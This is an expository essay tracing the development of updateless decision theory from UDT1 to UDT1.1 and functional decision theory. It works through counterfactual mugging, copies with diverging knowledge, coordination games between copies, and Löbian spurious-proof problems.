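In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) turns this into an argument for paying. AlephNeil argues that, for the purposes of choosing, a point at which Omega predicts the agent is equivalent to a point at which the agent itself chooses on the same information. The mugging then becomes a game in which the agent must say yes or no without knowing which of two equally likely branches it is on. Saying yes costs $100 on one branch and wins $10,000 on the other, so almost anyone would say yes. But the equivalence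 relies on strong premises, including that a person does not differ in principle from an automaton that functions identically. Someone who is sure that he is the original, and who cares only about what happens to the original in the actual world, has no reason to accept the equivalence.

### Learning without updating

An agent that never updates sounds incapable of learning anything. Dai's second example shows how it can.

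An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. The balls come out one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability, *q*, that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ *q* if the ball is red and log₂(1 − *q*) if it is white, so a confident mistake greatly lowers its score. The agent's input is the list of colours drawn so far, and it wants the highest average total score over all the orders in which the balls could come out.

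Suppose the first two balls were red. A Bayesian would update, note that three of the remaining eight balls are red, and say 3/8. UDT1 keeps every order in the calculation, including all the ones that start with a white ball. But what it says on the input "red, red" makes no difference to its score in those. It matters only in the orders that start with two reds, which have a prior probability of 1/12 if the third ball is also red and 5/36 if the third ball is white. The only part of the expected score that depends on *q* is therefore

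(1/12) log₂ *q* + (5/36) log₂(1 − *q*),

which is highest at *q* = 3/8. The Bayesian gets the same answer because updating divides both weights by 2/9, the prior probability of drawing two reds, and dividing both by the same number doesn't change where the maximum is.

In the run that Dai prints, the agent outputs 1/2, then 4/9, 3/8, 3/7 and so on, reaching 0 once the red balls have run out. Its total score is about −7.98. An agent that ignored the draws and always output 1/2 would score −10.

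As with the commuter's umbrella, what the agent says after one series of draws doesn't affect its score after any other, so it acts just as an updating agent would.

People often misread "updateless" as meaning that the agent ignores what it sees. In the discussion below cousin_it's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), a commenter called Vaniver thought it unwise to carry ignorance forward, and objected that a blackjack player shouldn't be thinking about the cards he drew in other universes. JGWeissman replied that the agent does use its evidence, to identify what its decision affects, which may include events in more than one universe. What a blackjack player does with a ten and a six affects only the hands in which he holds a ten and a six, so he can ignore the rest. He would have to consider other hands only if something in them depended on what he would do with this one.

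*Updateless Decision Theory* describes UDT1 as EDT with the observations dropped from the formula. Taken literally, that would make the commuter choose the same act under grey and clear skies. In McAllister's version of the formula, however, *X* still appears inside M. The agent uses *X* to specify which of its possible outputs it is now deciding, but not to rule out worlds.

The complaint is partly right, since worlds the agent knows are not actual can affect what it does. In a comment on Nesov's post, a reader called Caspian proposed No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent's prior is that it will meet either No-mega, with probability *p*, or Omega, with probability 1 − *p*. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. No-mega still counts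 in this calculation after the agent meets Omega, because No-mega's payment depends on what the agent would do when Omega asks.

Another commenter replied that No-mega is far less likely than Omega once Omega has appeared, and that an opposite being who rewards payers is about as likely as No-mega. The second point is better for an updateless agent, because the two beings' effects on its decision would roughly cancel out if they were equally likely in its prior. The first point, if it relies on having met Omega, requires an update that the agent doesn't make. What the agent should do therefore depends heavily on a prior that it can't correct from observations.

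### What Dai left open

Dai named two major problems that his theory did not solve. One was logical uncertainty. He didn't explain how the "mathematical intuition" could estimate what would follow from outputs that *S* will never return, and he called the use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty a temporary placeholder.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give an example of how badly this can go wrong. An agent that knows its own source code can take and keep either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 gets it more than taking the $10 would. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Suppose there were a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". The agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second half, because in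 ordinary logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, when one can prove that much about a statement, one can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent's reasoning contains no logical error, and learning more would not correct it. The agent lacks an account of what "if I took the $10" should mean when it can prove that it won't. M has to provide that account, so this is a serious gap, even though it causes no trouble in an example as simple as the mugging. Demski and Garrabrant list this kind of reasoning among the major open problems, along with how to combine Dai's theory with logical uncertainty at all.

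The other problem was how to translate preferences. People care about things like money, friends and not being in pain, but the theory needs a utility function over the execution histories of programs. Dai made the task harder by suggesting that, by default, the agent should consider every mathematical structure, because all of them might exist physically. Someone would then have to specify what the agent wants from all of mathematics, or at least from the parts that depend on its decisions.

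Selfish preferences are particularly awkward because a utility function over histories can't express "money for me". In *Can you control the past?*, each of the identical twins wants money for itself. A utility function can favour the agent in the left-hand room, but if both twins have that function, both will want the money to go to the left-hand room. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) observes that the theory assumes such preferences away, although humans seem to have them. The theory also assumes that the agent can read its own source code, which humans can't do. Dai wrote there that he was no longer sure the theory was even on the right track.

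## 2009: Why an agent cannot steer a copy with knowledge the copy lacks

In Dai's version of the mugging, the agent and Omega's simulation of it both receive the input "heads", so a single output determines what both do. Copies usually diverge, because they wake up in different rooms and hear different news, and soon each knows things the other doesn't. In August 2009, Nesov posted a comment on LessWrong about how much control an agent keeps over a copy once their knowledge differs. His answer is the main reason for an agent with copies to choose a policy without updating.

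### The copy on the spaceship

Suppose a woman sends a perfect simulation of her mind away on a spaceship. Nesov held that she can control what it does as long as neither receives observations from outside, because the two computations are then identical. He called this logical control. Like Carlsmith's control over the distant whiteboard, it doesn't weaken with distance.

The two can also learn new things without diverging. If the ship is one light year away, she can seal up today's newspaper unread and transmit its text to the ship. A year later, the simulation receives and reads the text, and she opens her own copy. Both have learned the same thing at the same stage of their deliberations, so they are still running one computation on one input. The ship can send its own news back in the same way. With a steady stream in both directions, both minds would know everything either side had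 recorded up to a year ago, and could use all of it in deciding what both will do.

Nesov claims that if she reads this morning's paper early, she can't use what she learns, or any conclusion she draws from it, to control the simulation. If the paper reports an asteroid in the ship's path, she may conclude that the simulation should steer left. However firmly she decides on "left", her decision doesn't control the simulation, because the simulation hasn't read about the asteroid and nothing in its computation takes the asteroid as an input.

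If she could do this, she could also send messages faster than light. She could agree with the ship's crew that the simulation will raise its right hand if a coin on Earth lands heads and its left hand if it lands tails. She would then look at the coin, and the crew would learn the result from the simulation a year before any signal could reach them. But the simulation's program never receives the result as input, so the simulation will raise the same hand however the coin lands, though she may be able to work out which.

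Nesov thought the same limit explained why an agent shouldn't update in counterfactual mugging. The agent wants to control what happens in another possible world, so it can't rely on an observation specific to its own world. He added that it may update on part of what it knows, if it can work out what depends on what and which knowledge it can use to control which things.

### One function, two inputs

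Both copies compute the same function *f*, which takes an observation and returns an act. If one copy observes O₁ and the other observes O₂, the first does *f*(O₁) and the second does *f*(O₂).

If O₁ and O₂ are the same, the function has the same value for the agent and its copy, so an agent that settles the value for itself also settles it for its copy, as in the twin case. If they differ, the function's value at one observation in general leaves its value at the other open. Suppose the observations are "red" and "blue" and the acts are "pay" and "keep". There are four possible functions. An agent that sees red and decides to pay rules out two of them. Under one of the remaining two, the copy that sees blue pays, and under the other it keeps its money.

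The copies still share *f*. An agent that wants its choice to determine both its own act and the copy's must therefore choose *f*, which is a policy.

But choosing a policy isn't enough if the agent's private knowledge affects which policy it picks. Picking a policy is also a computation that both copies perform. Call it *g*, a function that takes the information a copy relies on and returns a policy. If one copy relies on having seen red and the other on having seen blue, the first will follow *g*(red) and the second *g*(blue), which may be different policies. To guarantee that they pick the same policy, both must give *g* the same information, which means leaving out whatever only one of them knows. Each then uses its own observation to look up its act in the policy.

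All this requires that both copies run *f*. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Someone who can rewrite one of the agents after the copying should make it defect, because the other agent's program stays the same. But someone writing *f*, the program that both will run, should make it cooperate.

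### The colour game

A small game shows what goes wrong when private knowledge affects the choice of policy. Two copies sit in separate rooms. A fair coin determines which of them sees a red card and which sees a blue one. Each may then pay $1 to send the other $10. Both know the rules, and each cares only about its own money.

| Policy | The red copy gets | The blue copy gets | Value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
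| Pay on both colours | $9 | $9 | $9 |
| Pay on red only | −$1 | $10 | $4.50 |
| Pay on blue only | $10 | −$1 | $4.50 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, each copy has an even chance of seeing either colour, so a policy's value is the average of the two middle columns, which is highest for paying on both colours.

Now one copy sees red, updates, and ranks the four policies again. It knows that only the red copy's column applies to it, so "pay on blue only" looks best, at $10. The blue copy reasons the same way from its own column and prefers "pay on red only". Each then carries out its own part of the policy it picked, which is to keep its dollar. As a result, each copy gets nothing when it could have had $9.

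Here *g*(red) and *g*(blue) are different policies, and together they produce an outcome neither copy was aiming for. Each copy picked a policy under which the other would pay, but its choice did not affect the other.

Both copies know everything about the rooms that an outsider could describe. The red copy can infer that the other sees blue, and the blue copy that the other sees red. Each copy's only private knowledge is which of the two it is. This leads them to disagree because each wants money for itself. If both wanted to maximise their combined winnings, they would agree after seeing their cards on how to rank the policies, with $18 for paying on both colours, $9 for paying on one and $0 for never paying. Updating would then do no harm in this game.

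Dai describes a selfish agent of this kind in *Where do selfish values come from?*. It starts by caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Because it can foresee losing its present values, it would rewrite itself to keep them if it could. In the colour game, an agent that rewrote itself before seeing its card would weight each copy's money by its prior probability of being that copy. Commenters on LessWrong noted some limits to this remedy. An agent may be unable to reprogram itself without first observing something, for example because it needs an external device, or it may not know that it has copies.

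### When only one copy can act

The two-player game allows another explanation of why a copy should pay. Both copies run the same program and face the same choice, except that their cards differ in colour. An EDT agent that sees red might pay because it takes its own payment as good evidence that the blue copy will pay too. It would then get the $9 even though it had updated on its card.

This explanation fails if only the copy that sees red has a choice. Before the toss, a policy of paying gives each copy an even chance of losing $1 and an even chance of receiving $10, so it is worth

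½ × (−$1) + ½ × $10 = $4.50.

Once a copy has seen red and updated, paying only loses it $1. Correlation with the blue copy's action can't help, because the blue copy has no action to take. An EDT agent therefore refuses to pay, however similar the two copies are.

The copies' acts are still linked, but across different possible worlds. If the coin had landed the other way, the other copy would have seen red. It would have had the same input as this copy has now, so it would have done the same thing. *f*(red) therefore determines both acts. If *f*(red) is "pay", this copy loses $1 in the actual world and would have received $10 in the other. A copy that updates on the toss gives the other world no weight, so it counts the $1 loss but not the $10 gain.

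The game is therefore much like counterfactual mugging without a predictor, except that the one who benefits from the payment is real and in the next room. The red copy can send the money by ordinary causal means, but after updating it has no selfish reason to. The argument about *f* and *g* doesn't settle whether the $4.50 it would have expected before the toss gives it a reason now.

A comment under *Where do selfish values come from?* gives an even simpler case. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the resulting two will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. If he thinks he is equally likely to become either, then before the copying he values the first option at ½ and the second at 1, so he hopes the chooser will pick the second. But if the chooser is still an egoist, it will pick the first. If the original knows this, he would want to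 become some other kind of agent before he is copied.

Cooper and colleagues trace such conflicts to a mismatch between the entities an agent thinks it might be and the entities whose policies depend on its own. When these differ, CDT can fail to recommend the policy that is best ex ante, and they note that EDT can too. In the colour game, a copy that sees red is certain that it isn't the blue one, yet both follow the policy it is considering. Cooper and colleagues are therefore interested in theories of belief that let an agent give some probability to being an instance that would naturally have a different observation. If the copy that sees red still gave probability ½ to being the blue one, it would value paying at $4.50 and so would pay. This seems a serious drawback of such theories, since the copy would hold that belief while looking at a red card.

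Dai's algorithm gets the same result without any odd beliefs. If the agent's utility function gives equal weight to both copies' money, returning "pay" on the input "red" is worth $4.50 in either version of the game, whatever happens on "blue". So the algorithm can find the best policy here one input at a time.

### What both copies know

So far, the private knowledge has been about which copy one is, but private knowledge of ordinary facts about the world has the same limit. We can see this by changing the earlier version in which both copies may pay, so that the equipment carrying money to the red copy is unreliable. Half the time it delivers only 40 cents of the $10. A lamp in the red room lights up when this is about to happen, but the blue copy can't see it.

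When the lamp is on, the blue copy's dollar is largely wasted, and the red copy knows this. Before the toss, both would prefer the blue copy to pay only when the lamp is off, which would be worth $6.75 to each of them on average. But no policy can make the blue copy do this, because it has the same input whether the lamp is on or off. The best available policy is to pay on both colours regardless of the lamp, which is worth $6.60. Each copy would get 15 cents more on average if the lamp were visible from both rooms.

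If the lamp instead warned of a fault in the equipment that carries the red copy's own payment, the policy could use the warning by assigning "keep" to "red, with the lamp on" and "pay" to "red, with the lamp off". An agent can therefore act on private knowledge in any way its policy specifies, but it can't make its copy act on that knowledge.

Updating on information shared with a copy was harmless on the spaceship, but it isn't always. In counterfactual mugging, the agent shares its input with the simulated copy, yet it refuses to pay if it updates on that input, because updating rules out the world in which paying earns $10,000.

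*Towards a New Decision Theory* gives a stricter test. An agent may ignore a possible world if that world's program neither calls the agent with its present input nor logically depends on the agent's output in any other way. In the colour game, a world where the experimenters cancelled the game passes this test, because nobody there sees a red card. Both copies may ignore it once they know the game is on. The world where the coin landed the other way fails, because the other copy sees red there. In the mugging, the world where the coin landed tails also fails, because Omega's prediction there depends on what the agent does on "heads".

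### Differences that leave the acts linked

The argument also relied on the premise that a function's value at one input doesn't constrain its value at another. This is true of functions in general, but it may not hold for a particular *f*. If *f* starts by discarding the colour of the card, then *f*(red) and *f*(blue) must be equal, because the inputs differ only in colour. A copy that knows this about its own program can determine both outputs by choosing one.

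Nesov once assumed that to control something, an agent must find itself in that thing's definition, but he later rejected this as too narrow. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), he writes Newcomb's problem as a program whose predictor, like Dai's *S′*, has different code from the agent's but the same output. An agent that searched for its own code would find only the place where it takes the boxes, and would wrongly conclude that the $1,000,000 doesn't depend on its decision. Nesov's agent instead tries to prove what follows from each possible decision. It proves that the program pays $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one box. The agent usually can't prove in advance which decision it will make, but it can make a statement about that decision true by deciding.

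The same method applies to the coloured cards. If a copy can prove "if I pay on red, the program pays on blue", it can rely on that even though the two copies' cards differ in colour. But it may have no such proof if the program's choice could depend on the colour in some complicated way.

A weaker correlation between the copies' acts may still justify paying. Suppose that, given either act by the red copy, the blue copy does the same with probability *q*. For an EDT agent that sees red, paying is then worth 9*q* − (1 − *q*) and keeping is worth 10 × (1 − *q*), so paying is better if *q* is above 0.55. Soares and Fallenstein likewise think it prudent to cooperate in their prisoner's dilemma when the opponent is guaranteed to match one's move 90% of the time. Cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025)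 extends the case of identical copies to agents that share only some functional subroutines, such as several AIs built on the same base model. Their acts are still evidence about one another.

So if control means a guarantee that doesn't depend on further facts about *f*, an agent can control a copy with different observations *only* through their shared policy. That claim is too strong if a reliable correlation counts as control. The correlation is also least dependable in the cases where it matters most to the colour game. A copy that thinks "I am the red one, so I want only blue to pay" has let the card affect its reasoning, and a copy that pays because it ignores the card is already partly following a shared policy. In the version with one chooser, no value of *q* would help.

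### Who does the controlling

Nate Soares of MIRI objects to saying that a person can control the past or a distant stranger. In his comments on Carlsmith's essay, he distinguishes a person, with all their memories and present sensations, from the decision algorithm the person follows, which is much smaller and runs in many more places. On his view, the algorithm controls what follows each of its instances, and it also controls the person.

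He illustrates this with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between going for a stag, which they can catch only together, and settling for a hare. In the example, Soares and Carlsmith play from opposite sides of a room. Both recognise the game, do the same short calculation and go for the stag. Soares says that the calculation controls both of them and that neither controls the other. He then changes the task so that each must draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if the two pictures are identical. Trying to guess an obvious subject wouldn't work, because the choice now draws on details of each man that the other lacks.

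Soares treats exact copies with identical experiences as a different case, in which "you" refers to both of them at once. Once they see different things, each can use "me" for itself alone.

Carlsmith replied that he could still feel a sense of control over someone who would reliably choose as he did. He thought Soares's way of talking was coherent, but expected their debate would soon be about wording. This seems right about the stag hunt, where they agree on what each hunter will do and why. Soares's version does make the limit on control easier to see. A person's private observations belong to that person, and the shared algorithm covers only what both instances feed into it. Soares adds that people have some choice about what they feed in. They can let everything they are experiencing influence a decision, or they can reduce the problem to a simple abstract form that many others would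 solve in the same way. The red copy reduces the problem in this way if it sets aside its card until it has chosen a policy.

Nesov had similar doubts about whether copies that have already diverged can control each other. In a later discussion of choosing whole policies, he thought it was clear how an agent that hasn't yet observed anything controls both of its later copies, but far from clear how one of those copies could control the other.

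### Knowledge gained by calculation

Even an agent that never updates on its observations can face this problem. In the 2009 discussions, Dai found a case in which the dependence disappears although nobody observes anything new.

Two agents that reason in similar but not identical ways play a prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second sees the first one's move before choosing its own. If the second is an ordinary Bayesian, seeing the move ends any correlation between them, because its own choice can't be further evidence about a move it already knows. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, defecting gets it 3 instead of 2 if the first player cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if the first player defected. It therefore defects, and a first player that expects this also defects. An updateless second player doesn't update on the move it has seen, so the correlation remains and both can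 cooperate.

Suppose the second player has enough computing power to simulate the first and work out its move. The result follows from what the second player already knew about the first player's program, so it isn't an observation. But it removes the second player's uncertainty about the first player's move, and Dai reasoned that without uncertainty there is no correlation. The second player therefore defects. The first player expects this and defects too, so each gets 1 when they could have had 2.

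In Dai's theory, the outcome depends on the "mathematical intuition" subroutine. If the subroutine is designed to be as accurate as possible, it will run the full simulation whenever it can. The second player might do better with a less accurate subroutine, but the algorithm chooses only its own output, not how the subroutine works.

Nesov questioned whether the stronger player would do this. He argued that exact simulation is crude, and that an agent could often prove general facts about the other program instead. The first player's move might also depend on the second's, in which case the simulation wouldn't yield a plain "cooperate" or "defect". Dai answered that a player with more computing power could keep simulating until the first player ran out of time and had to act. When Nesov asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection, Dai replied that it had no choice, because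 the theory treats the subroutine as a black box. Dai also didn't think simulation was always a mistake, since in rock-paper-scissors a player would obviously want to know the other's move.

A later commenter asked how the weaker player could foresee this, given that it can't simulate the stronger one. Perhaps it could reason that any player able to simulate it would stop treating the two moves as correlated and defect. Dai's example needs some step like this, because if the weaker player failed to foresee the defection and cooperated, the stronger player would benefit from its extra computing power.

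Exact copies can end up choosing differently in the same way if one of them has a faster computer. Suppose the red copy has time to work out that the blue copy will pay. It can then keep its own dollar and collect $10. If the blue copy has allowed for this, it won't pay, and both get nothing. The red copy's extra knowledge is private, like the morning paper on Earth, but it comes from thinking. To preserve the dependence between their choices, the red copy would have to deliberately ignore some logical facts. Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that it still wasn't clear how to make the most obvious version of that idea work.

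## 2010: Choosing one policy for copies that see different things

Dai's 2009 algorithm, UDT1, chooses an output for the input it has received without taking into account what it would do with any other input. This causes no problem in the colour game, but in February 2010 Dai posted a game in which it does.

### Two copies with different numbers

Omega tells an agent that there are now two copies of it, numbered 1 and 2, and that it is copy 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without communicating. If they choose different options, each gets $10; otherwise, both get nothing.

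| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on both numbers | A | A | $0 |
| B on both numbers | B | B | $0 |
| A on 1, B on 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B on 1, A on 2 | B | A | $10 |

People find this easy. One LessWrong reader paired 1 with A and 2 with B, following the order of the alphabet, and expected his copy to think of the same pairing. Dai replied that he hadn't meant the puzzle to be hard for people. He wanted to know whether an algorithm could solve it just by working out how its copies' outputs depend on one another.

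Suppose UDT1 receives the input "1". Let *q* be the probability that the other copy returns A. If *q* is the same whatever this copy does, returning A is worth $10 × (1 − *q*) and returning B is worth $10 × *q*. This copy therefore can't determine what to output on 1 until the output on 2 is settled. The other copy runs the same algorithm, so it can't settle its output on 2 without knowing the output on 1.

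Dai tried two assumptions about how the outputs are related. If returning A on 1 implies that the other copy returns A on 2, then by symmetry returning B implies that the other copy returns B, and neither output can earn anything. If returning A instead implies that the other copy returns B, then returning B implies that it returns A, and both outputs look worth $10. Either way, the agent is indifferent, so it might as well return A. The other copy reasons the same way and also returns A, so both get nothing.

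A copy that ignored its number and tossed a fair coin would do better, averaging $5, but it would not use the only information that distinguishes the two copies.

UDT1 fails here because it considers one input at a time. Updating caused the problem in the colour game, but UDT1 doesn't update. Even copies that did update would agree on how to rank the policies, since every policy gives both copies the same payoff. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best policy, because of the dependence between the agent's instances. He suspected that timeless decision theory had the same bug, but he wasn't sure.

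### UDT1.1

Dai's revised algorithm, UDT1.1, chooses a whole policy before it considers its input:

1. It receives an input, *X*, and sets it aside.
2. It lists every policy it might be implementing.
3. For each policy, it works out what would happen in all the world programs it cares about if it implemented that policy.
4. It selects the policy with the highest expected utility.
5. It looks up what that policy assigns to *X*, and returns that.

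McAllister writes the expected utility of a policy *f* as

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*),

where the sum again runs over the possible lists of execution histories. If *f*\* is the policy with the highest value, the algorithm returns *f*\*(*X*). The input no longer appears inside M, the "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities. The agent can therefore do the whole calculation once, remember *f*\*, and never calculate an expected utility again.

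This makes M's task easier in the number game. Under UDT1, M had to estimate what the other copy would return for input 2 if this one returned A for input 1. A policy already specifies both outputs, so M only has to work out what the pair would earn.

One reader objected that an agent can no longer choose what happens on 2 once it has seen the 1. McAllister answered that a program can receive an input without reading it, for instance by leaving the input in external memory until the program has chosen a policy. They eventually agreed that "input" should mean only the information an agent has not yet processed, and that anything it has processed counts as part of its program. This restricts the theory, because a copy whose number has already influenced how it ranks policies is no longer running quite the same program as the other copy.

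UDT1.1 also needs a rule for breaking ties, because two policies in the number game are worth $10. If copy 1 picks "A on 1, B on 2" while copy 2 picks "B on 1, A on 2", both return A and get nothing. Any fixed rule works, such as taking the first tied policy on the list, because both copies have the same list and rule. If each picked between the two policies at random, they would agree only half the time and average $5, no better than copies that ignored their numbers and tossed coins.

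Near-copies can't rely on sharing such a rule. Another reader imagined Omega labelling the agents ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2. Suppose each agent breaks the tie by giving option A to whichever suit comes first. If the spades agent uses the order in bridge, where spades come first, and the clubs agent uses alphabetical order, both will choose A.

The number game and the colour game show that an agent needs to rank whole policies and to do so without updating. The table gives what each copy receives if both follow the same procedure and break ties the same way. In these games, UDT1 and UDT1.1 value both copies' money equally, while the agent that updates is selfish.

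| Procedure | Colour game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| Compares outputs for one input, without updating (UDT1) | $9 | $0 |
| Updates, then ranks policies | $0 | $10 |
| Ranks policies without updating (UDT1.1) | $9 | $10 |

Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason to expect policy selection to do at least as well as updating. An agent that selects policies can always choose the policy of acting as if it had updated on everything it saw, but an updating agent can't always act as the best policy would require. The same argument applies to UDT1, because whatever UDT1 would do is also one of the available policies. However, the argument only shows that the best policy is at least as good ex ante, and it doesn't account for the effort of finding that policy.

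### Could a better intuition rescue UDT1?

McAllister was not convinced that Dai's game refuted the original algorithm. UDT1 leaves M unspecified, and he found an M that makes it succeed. On input 1, this M assigns probability 1 to copy 2 returning B, whatever copy 1 returns, and on input 2 it assigns probability 1 to copy 1 returning A. Copy 1 therefore returns A, copy 2 returns B, and both get $10.

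Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had decided what the copies should do and then written an M with that answer built in. Nesov pointed out that the same method could make UDT1 take the worst option in any problem.

McAllister then tried to derive M from conditions that didn't specify the right answer. M had to predict with certainty what would follow from each output, its predictions had to match what the agent received, and they had to remain accurate if someone altered one copy's output without altering the other copy. He worked through the possible cases by hand and found that the agent won the game with every M that met all three conditions.

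Two of them did, one for each winning policy, and Nesov objected that nothing in the conditions favoured either. He thought M's estimate should then be uncertain, because certainty would require M to have somehow deduced which of the two would happen. M was also supposed to be a general method for estimating what programs do, not something the builder fills in anew for each game. He allowed that a slight bias might be enough. If copy 1 thinks the other is slightly more likely to return B, and copy 2 thinks the other is slightly more likely to return A, each will do what the other expects.

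McAllister was right that UDT1, as Dai defined it, can win this game. But choosing an M that predicts A on input 1 and B on input 2 in effect means choosing a policy outside the algorithm, whereas UDT1.1 chooses the policy within the algorithm. McAllister also doubted that his conditions would be enough in other games, and in some simple games they are not.

### Reaching an equilibrium and choosing a good one

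One can think of an agent's instances at different observations as players in a game. If the agent doesn't update, all the players have the same utility function, and a policy specifies what each of them does. The relevant concept from game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

The best policy is always an equilibrium, because if one player could raise the shared payoff by acting differently, the policy with that change would be better. But an equilibrium may not be the best policy, because improving on it may require two players to change at once.

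In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it on LessWrong) uses two games to separate these issues. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

In the matching game, Alice and Bob each win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The game has two equilibria, and the players have to find the better one. Slepnev holds that UDT1 can find it. Alice and Bob have the same input, so UDT1 can compare what happens if everyone with that input presses 1 with what happens if everyone with that input presses 2.

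In the instruction game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both players obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, so the players don't have to choose among several. Slepnev nevertheless holds that UDT1 can't reach this equilibrium and UDT1.1 can.

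He is thinking of versions of both algorithms that use proofs instead of probabilities. When told to press button 1, UDT1 searches for a proof of a statement such as "if all my instances with this input press 1, I get $500". It can't easily find one because the payoff also depends on a player who may have received the other instruction. UDT1.1 searches for proofs about whole policies, and can easily prove that each player gets $500 if both press whatever button the experimenter names.

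A commenter replied that obeying is plainly better unless it makes the other player less likely to obey. The payoffs support this. Let *a* be the probability that the other player obeys if this one does, and *b* the probability that the other obeys if this one doesn't. Obeying is worth $100 + $400 × *a*, and disobeying is worth $100 × *b*. Obeying is therefore worth more unless the players are certain to do opposite things, in which case both choices are worth $100. A version of UDT1 that used probabilities would almost always obey. Slepnev accepted that the difference between the algorithms might become less clear in that setting, and said that nobody could tell until someone had formalised M.

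The same goes for his answer to the suggestion that UDT1.1 only breaks ties. He imagined a version of Dai's game in which both copies prefer one of the winning combinations, which removes the tie, and argued that UDT1 would still fail for lack of a proof. Suppose "A on 1, B on 2" pays $12 and the reverse pays $10. A UDT1 agent that thinks the other copy is equally likely to choose A or B values A at $6 and B at $5 on input 1, and A at $5 and B at $6 on input 2, so its copies choose A on 1 and B on 2 and win the $12.

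The matching game becomes a harder test for UDT1 agents that use probabilities if Alice is shown a red card and Bob a blue one. Because their inputs now differ, neither agent considers what would happen if both switched buttons together. If Alice is more than two-thirds sure that Bob will press 1 whatever she does, she should press 1 as well, because the chance of $100 is then worth more than the chance of $200. If Bob expects the same of Alice, he also presses 1, so they each win $100 and their expectations about each other are correct. If they were certain of those expectations, they would meet all three of McAllister's conditions.

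Pressing 1 on both colours is locally but not globally optimal. Changing the output for either colour alone would make things worse, but changing both would double the winnings. The three-junction version of the absent-minded driver similarly has a stable plan that isn't the best one. UDT1.1 finds the best policy in the matching game because it compares all four directly.

Local and global optimality coincide when a policy's ex ante value is a sum of parts that each depend on the output for a single observation. The agent can then find the best policy by improving one output at a time. This is the case for the commuter's umbrella and the colour game. In the number game, the value of one output depends on the outputs for other observations, so the policy's value can't be split into such parts.

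### Players who aren't copies

Slepnev went further and concluded from the game-theoretic reading that in any game where all the players have the same utility function, everyone following the best joint policy is an equilibrium that gives each of them the most they could get. So a player can adopt that policy without proving anything about how the others think. The others needn't be copies, as long as they are reasonably rational, because nobody gains by departing from it.

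A reader pointed out that this justifies assuming the others will follow the policy, but doesn't guarantee that they will. If Bob is going to press 1 for his own reasons, Alice gets nothing by pressing 2. Slepnev agreed with that wording and said he was still unsure about the whole idea. The objection seems right, because exact copies are guaranteed to pick the same policy by running the same program, while rational strangers who share a goal only have good reason to expect it.

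Slepnev deliberately excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where the players value the same outcome differently, from his argument. Dai had examined such cases using a harder version of his own game. Two agents are identical except in what they want, and each must choose C or D. If they choose the same, both get 0. If they choose differently, the one who chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4. Each agent prefers the policy under which it chooses D and the other chooses C, so if each follows its own ranking, both choose D and get 0. A tie-breaking rule can't help, because neither agent has two policies tied for best.

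Dai's numbered copies can choose according to what they wanted before they received their numbers, but these two agents never shared an earlier standpoint. Dai concluded that logical dependence might never be enough to produce a fair outcome between agents with different preferences, since it wasn't always enough for one agent and its copy. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* lists game theory among the areas to which updateless decision theory has failed to generalise.

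### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, presented a successor to timeless decision theory. Like its predecessor, the theory has an agent choose as though it controls the output of its own computation, which they call its decision function. On observing *x*, the agent takes the act *a* that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)].

Here V is the agent's utility, P is its set of probabilities and G is a graph of logical and causal dependencies. The "do" applies to the output of the decision function instead of the physical act. The formula also differs from CDT's because it doesn't condition on *x*, which only determines which output the agent imagines setting.

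In the number game, the function's outputs on 1 and on 2 are therefore separate items in the graph. A copy that sees 1 imagines setting its output on 1. Unless the graph also shows how the output on 2 would change with it, the copy faces the same problem that UDT1 couldn't solve.

Yudkowsky and Soares knew this, and say in a footnote that they prefer a version that evaluates policies instead of acts. They add that the difference matters in certain dilemmas with several agents, but not in any that their paper discusses. Slepnev was mystified that the theory had apparently gone back to UDT1. His complaint is fair to the formula in the main text, but not to the version Yudkowsky and Soares preferred.

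The policy version adds a node to the graph for the whole policy, and the outputs on 1 and 2 both depend on it. The agent imagines setting this node to each of the four policies, finds that they earn $0, $0, $10 and $10, and applies one of the best two to its number. MacDermott and colleagues build this into their own definition of functional decision theory, which modifies CDT to choose the best decision rule and use a logical notion of causality.

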